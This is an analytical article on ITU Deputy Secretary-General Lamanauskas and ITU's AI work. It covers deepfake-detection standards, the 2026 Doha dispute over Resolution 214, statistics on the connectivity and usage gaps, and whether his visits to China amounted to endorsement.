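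The work on media authenticity began in May 2024. Lamanauskas told EuroDIG that ITU, ISO, IEC and others, including the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, would cooperate on watermarking and deepfake detection. The collaboration's first results, released in July 2025, were two papers about standards for deepfake detection. The papers may help governments choose between existing methods, but that is modest progress on a problem he had described as urgent.

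He could announce such projects but not direct them, because ITU's members write the standards with support from Onoe's bureau. Bogdan-Martin has been more general. Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) reports that when she opened the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha on 9 November 2026, she asked delegates to help countries deal with technologies that are advancing faster than institutions can adapt.

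A week later, ITU and the presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched the Antalya AI Pledge, described in a press release by ITU (2026). Companies and governments that sign it commit to measurable action on AI's environmental footprint, in line with recognised international standards. The pledge is voluntary, but it is close to what Lamanauskas wanted in 2024, when he asked AI companies to publish their emissions data.

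### Can standards keep up, and whose values do they carry?

Bogdan-Martin's remark about institutions is also an obvious criticism of standards. AI companies release new models every few months, while experts from dozens of countries need time to agree on a text. ITU can fairly reply that its approval process is quick and that a good standard doesn't have to describe a particular model. A method for signing a video works whichever system made the video, and a method for measuring electricity use can outlast the computer it was written for.

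That reply works for stable, technical matters. It is less convincing for AI agents, because experts are still identifying the security threats while companies deploy them. The authenticity group took more than a year to produce its first papers, and a fast approval procedure only helps once there is a draft. Governments that face an urgent risk will probably have to act first and adopt a standard later.

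Disputes about values are harder for standards to deal with. Engineers can agree on how to measure whether a hiring system favours men, but not on how large a difference the law should allow, or whether an employer should use the system at all. Even the video label involves such a choice. If the signed record has to identify who filmed the video, it will help a court check evidence but also help a repressive government find whoever filmed a protest.

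Lamanauskas does not claim that standards can settle such questions. In the keynote he gave them a supporting role, to "underpin and enable" frameworks tied to ethics and human rights. This puts political decisions before engineering, which seems right. But governments often disagree about the politics, and ITU's rules then let a single government block any text with regulatory implications. The texts that pass will tend to be technical, and members may not notice the choices about privacy or power in them.

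### The dispute over ITU's territory

Another objection is that other organisations already do this work. In *Resolution 214* (2022), ITU's members gave the agency a narrow mandate for AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies), and noted that UNESCO, the OECD and a joint committee of ISO and IEC were already writing principles or standards for AI. According to a 2025 internal review, ITU nevertheless had more than 100 AI activities. Its projects include an advisory service for farmers in Lesotho and a study group's work on robots. These may well be useful, but it is harder to explain why a telecommunications agency should run them.

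At the Doha conference, the United States wanted to cut back ITU's work on AI. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who opposed the change, described the US proposal a week earlier in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout Resolution 214, removed references to shared concerns and barred ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. Five other proposals, including one from African states and a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam, were more modest.

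This was a sharp turn, because the United States had helped propose the original resolution in 2022. As late as September 2024, it had joined Australia and Canada in asking for a further resolution on AI standards, according to an ITU conference document (2024). In early 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported. The American proposal was a greater threat to the governance meetings and policy advice that Lamanauskas had promoted than to technical standards for networks.

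The conference ended on 27 November. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the 179 participating states agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", to support international AI standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build skills. That is enough for most of the standards work to continue. The published priorities use the term AI and don't ban governance work, but they don't mention AI governance, regulation or ethics.

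The details are in the Final Acts, which 158 states signed. ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The public therefore cannot yet see how much of the American proposal survived, or what came of an older dispute over the internet. Some states wanted to reopen negotiations on the International Telecommunication Regulations. The Internet Society, which defends the present system of shared management, opposed that and any wider role for ITU in running internet addresses. Alexander, a former US official who worked on these disputes, wrote during the conference that they appeared to be fading.

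ITU's best answer to concerns about overlap is its work with ISO and IEC. Their shared database and joint summits make it easier to see who is writing which standards, although they cannot stop two bodies from writing similar ones. ITU can also point out that its members asked for much of the growth in its AI work, since it reports that its Council has called for more AI activities. ITU has the strongest claim to set standards where AI runs inside networks or where media travel across them. It depends much more on its partners' expertise for robots and farming, where Lamanauskas's advice from the 2022 campaign, that ITU should be clear about what it does best, is especially relevant.

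## How does he propose to close AI gaps between countries, and what has he said in China?

Lamanauskas expects AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless the poorer ones get better networks, more skills and a say in the rules. His proposals would mainly help people use AI that others have built, and do much less to change who owns the computers it runs on. His few documented remarks in China make similar points, though people can still disagree about what his presence there means.

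### The people who are offline

At ITU's AI for Good summit in 2023, Lamanauskas said people were losing sight of the good that AI can do. As Bustos Iliescu reported in *2.7 billion people are still not even online*, he pointed to a collection of more than 280 AI projects that ITU had compiled with some 40 other UN agencies. By his count, 85 per cent of them related directly to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. He also listed the usual principles for ethical AI, such as transparency and fairness, but put most weight on inclusiveness, citing the number of people offline.

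He had already used the 2.7 billion figure in his 2022 election campaign. ITU's latest estimate, published on 3 November 2026, is 2 billion, or about 24 per cent of the world's population. Some of the fall may come from better data, because ITU revises its past estimates every year and has just cut its 2025 figure from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion. The long-term growth in internet use is much too large for revisions to explain. Lamanauskas (2025) told a UN commission in *Talking Points for 3-Minute Recorded Message* that 785 million people were online in 2003 and 5.5 billion in 2024.

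Two farmers can illustrate his argument about inequality. One has a phone and asks a chatbot what is killing her maize, while the other has no connection and loses part of her crop. AI has not directly harmed the second farmer, but she has fallen further behind the first. If the first farmer's bigger harvest lowers the local price, the second may also end up poorer than before.

Developers train AI systems largely on text and images from people who are online, so the systems tend to work worse in the languages of people who are offline. Those people then have less reason to connect. Lamanauskas touched on this when he said inclusiveness runs "from inclusive data sets to the ability to use AI". All of this is plausible, but it is a prediction, and the number of people offline does not measure how much AI has widened inequality so far.

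### No network, or a network people don't use

Some people are offline because they live where there is no mobile internet signal, which telecommunications officials call the coverage gap. Others live within reach of a signal but don't use it, which is the usage gap.

The usage gap is now far larger. According to ITU, 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, the oldest kind that handles mobile internet reasonably well. That leaves roughly 250 million people without one. Even if all of them are offline, about 1.75 billion others, or seven in every eight people offline, have a network nearby but do not use the internet.

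More masts would do little for most of them. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 per cent of average national income per person, about three times the usual target of 2 per cent. Only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. At AI for Good in July 2026, Cosmas Zavazava, who directs ITU's development bureau, said building networks was not enough and that connections must also be "affordable, reliable and usable" (ITU, *Opening Remarks, AI for Digital Infrastructure*, 2026).

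The coverage figure also doesn't reflect differences in quality. In high-income countries, 5G reaches 86 per cent of people and the average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 gigabytes a month. In low-income countries, the figures are 4 per cent and 3.4 gigabytes. A slow connection is enough for a lot of what AI can do, such as text conversations with a chatbot, which use very little data. It is much less useful to a clinic that wants to send scans to a diagnostic system all day.

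In high-income countries, 93 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. A year earlier, ITU had put the low-income figure at 23 per cent. A nine-point rise in one year would be remarkable, so revised estimates probably explain part of it.

### What countries need besides a connection

A country with good mobile coverage can still lack everything else its health ministry needs to give rural nurses an AI assistant: medical text in the local language, engineers who can test the answers, computers to run the system on, and rules about patients' records and about who is responsible for mistakes.

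Zavazava described such obstacles in another July speech, ITU's *Opening Remarks, Trustworthy GENIE.AI as an Open Source Foundation* (2026). He said many developing countries struggle to move from AI experiments to real use, for reasons including governance, transparency and digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and systems. The gap in regulation is also wide, with fewer than half of countries having an AI strategy in the ITU survey that Lamanauskas cited in 2024.

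In Bluesky posts from October and November 2025, Lamanauskas named much the same ways to spread the benefits of AI: infrastructure, skills, standards and policy or governance. A post he shared reported his advice to a conference on digital public infrastructure: "Stop funding sectors independently." He wanted money to go first into digital foundations that every sector could use. This fits with his view that health or farming specialists should govern AI in their own fields, since a clinic and a farm can share a network even if they need different rules.

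### The remedies, and what ITU can show for them

Lamanauskas's portfolio includes raising investment in digital infrastructure. ITU's best-known effort to do this is Partner2Connect, launched in 2021 to collect pledges from companies, governments and others to help people get online. By mid-2024 the pledges had passed 50 billion dollars, according to a headline published alongside Bogdan-Martin's address *We are the AI Generation*. That total could include investments that companies had already planned, and it does not show how much anyone has spent or how many people are online as a result.

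The results of training are harder still to judge. ITU launched an AI Skills Coalition in 2025 to offer courses with partner organisations, and skills were a main theme of that year's AI for Good summit. IT-Online (2025) reported that the summit and a parallel UN event drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries. Attendance doesn't measure what they learned. A useful measure would be how many officials finished a course and, within a year, had written a better contract or rejected a bad system. Gabriel of UNESCO told the Global Dialogue that reporting of outcomes is still limited across the UN's AI projects.

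Sharing policy experience is cheaper, and it probably suits ITU well. A regulator writing its first AI rules can learn from a neighbour's mistakes. Lamanauskas did this sort of work in Vanuatu and the British Virgin Islands. The danger is that officials copy rules from a country whose courts and companies are very different from their own.

He also wants developing countries to have more say in governance and standards. They already have formal equality at ITU, where any state present can block a standard with regulatory implications. But a small ministry may have nobody to spare for weeks of technical meetings, so paying for experts to attend could help it more than another invitation to participate.

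### Does a connection help if others own the computers?

Access and training help quite a lot at first. A chatbot runs in the provider's data centre, so a nurse with a cheap phone can use a powerful model even if her country has no AI chips. Training can help her notice when its answer is wrong. In this respect, Lamanauskas is right to start with people who have no access.

The limits appear when her ministry starts to depend on the system. The provider decides which languages to support, how much to charge and whether to serve the country at all. A small country has little to bargain with. Local companies that want to build their own systems have to rent computing power, often from abroad, and may lose their best engineers to the firms they rent it from.

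Models that anyone can download reduce this dependence because a ministry can adapt one and run it on servers of its choice, but the ministry still needs servers, electricity and engineers. So connectivity and training can narrow the gap in who uses AI while leaving the gap in who builds and controls it almost unchanged. Lamanauskas reported a demand for shared computing power when he closed the 2024 governance talks in Geneva, but the companies or governments that own the machines would have to provide it, and ITU cannot force them to.

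### Chongqing, November 2024

His best-documented appearance in China was at a seminar that ITU organised with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates China's telecommunications and technology industries. China Daily, a state newspaper, announced in *2024 ITU/MIIT High-Level Seminar to open in Liangjiang* (2024) that it would take place on 8 November in Liangjiang New Area in Chongqing, in south-west China. The organisers expected about 200 delegates from nearly 20 countries and planned sessions on radio frequencies, connectivity and green technology, as well as a Partner2Connect meeting and training. Lamanauskas was due to speak at the opening.

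He also gave an interview to a local outlet, Bridging News. According to *ITU Deputy Secretary-General* (Luo, 2024), he said that a few countries lead AI innovation and only a handful drive the discussion of AI policy, which makes it harder for the rest to deal with the technology's problems. He wanted more support for countries that are behind. He also mentioned biased algorithms, misinformation and data centres' energy use.

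All of that is Luo's paraphrase. The two direct quotations concern a report on practical uses of AI in fields such as farming and health, which ITU and MIIT released at the seminar. Lamanauskas said they had received about 200 cases from nearly 40 countries and chosen 50, and added, "I would consider that is a handbook." Twenty of the 50 came from China. Luo took this as a sign of how widely Chinese industries use AI, but it could equally reflect who heard about the call for cases and had staff to answer it. Twenty is a lot from one country for a report meant to show the world what AI can do, especially when a Chinese ministry helped to present it.

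### Shanghai and Wuzhen

Lamanauskas may have spoken in Shanghai five months earlier. The programme for a broadband congress there on 27 June 2024 lists him for a 9.40 keynote on AI and the digital divide. MWC Shanghai, the mobile industry's trade fair, also has a speaker page for him, with a biography but no year or session. These listings show that the organisers expected him, but they do not prove that he attended or record anything he said.

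The World Internet Conference is a Chinese-led body that holds a large annual meeting in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. Malcolm Johnson, who was ITU's Deputy Secretary-General before Lamanauskas, gave a speech on AI there on 21 October 2019. In *WIC2019*, Johnson (2019) praised China as "a leading global player on AI", described a set of Beijing AI principles and urged more Chinese companies to come to AI for Good. He also said that almost half the world was still offline, so the argument about access predates Lamanauskas's term.

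In his posts from October and November 2025, the months when the Wuzhen meeting usually takes place, Lamanauskas mentions Tallinn, Abu Dhabi, Baku and the climate conference in Brazil, but not Wuzhen. China Daily (2025) reported that the Wuzhen organisers came to ITU's AI for Good that July to run a workshop on responsible AI.

The World AI Conference is a separate event, which China holds in Shanghai. WIPO (2025), the UN's intellectual property agency, reported that Premier Li Qiang called for "universal access and inclusive benefits" at the 2025 conference. President Xi Jinping opened the next one on 17 July 2026. The UN sent a senior delegation, including Guterres and, according to UNDP (2026), the head of the UN Development Programme, Alexander De Croo. Fudan University (2026) recorded a speech by Houlin Zhao, ITU's former Secretary-General. The list of prominent guests in Jiemian's *Chair's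 Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) does not include Lamanauskas, but it names only a few leaders from an event with participants from more than 100 countries and organisations, so he could still have attended.

Governments also signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in the city. According to Jiemian, it is meant to help developing countries build, use and govern AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also listed offers of direct help, such as an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. This help overlaps considerably with what Lamanauskas wants existing UN agencies to provide. Poor countries may welcome help from both sources, but may also have to follow separate advice from each.

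### Ordinary work or endorsement?

Lamanauskas's reported message in Chongqing was close to what he had said elsewhere. He had talked about unequal access in Geneva in 2023, and about bias, disinformation and energy in Vilnius in June 2024. The main difference is that Luo's article doesn't mention human rights or AI on the battlefield, which Lamanauskas had also discussed in Vilnius. He may have avoided awkward subjects in front of his hosts, but the article is weak evidence of that because a Chinese journalist chose what to include from the interview.

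The visit appears to have been ordinary work. The seminars with MIIT began before he took office, as ITU's programme for the 2021 edition shows. ITU (2025) called them a "long-standing tradition" when it planned the next one for Geneva. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets with ITU secretary-general* (2024) reports that Bogdan-Martin, an American, met a Chinese vice premier in Beijing in February 2024. Lamanauskas's posts also record meetings with officials from Brazil, India, New Zealand and Slovakia. Visiting member states is a large part of his job, and China is one of the largest of them.

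The case for calling it endorsement depends more on what China gains than on what he said. When a UN official stands beside a ministry and recommends a joint report as a handbook, the ministry's examples gain some of the UN's authority. Lamanauskas's emphasis on access also suits China's presentation of itself as a champion of poorer countries' access to AI. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, described China's diplomacy at the 2026 conference as a challenge to American dominance. The Jiemian text of the chair's statement calls for fairness, a central role for the UN and AI under human control, but does not contain the phrase "human rights". If an official speaks only about access while in China, he leaves out human rights, the part of his argument that its government would find hardest to accept.

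This is part of a longer argument about Chinese influence in ITU. Houlin Zhao, who is Chinese, led the agency for eight years before Bogdan-Martin. Near the end of his tenure, ITU put China's annual contribution at 6.36 million Swiss francs, and an MIIT official, Chaofeng Xu, urged the agency to expand its work on AI. In its 2026 campaign for a seat on ITU's Council, China (2026) said its donations had supported ITU projects and training, including on AI innovation. A donor that pays for training can influence what officials from poorer countries learn, even if its intentions are generous.

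However, countries that give ITU more money do not get extra votes, and China holds none of the five elected posts now or in the next term. Alexander thinks the 2026 elections left democracies in control of the leadership, though China won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. She is a former US official and hardly neutral, but the results make it hard to argue that China runs the agency.

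Lamanauskas's visit was more likely ordinary work, on the available evidence. The joint report deserves more criticism than the trip, because readers could mistake a selection weighted towards one country for a neutral guide. Neither of the remarks that Luo quotes from Lamanauskas mentions China's approach to governing AI. Guterres went further in Shanghai, where he thanked China and praised Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative (Guterres, *Secretary-General*, 2026), though he also warned that AI should not be left to a handful of powers (UN News, *Guterres*, 2026).
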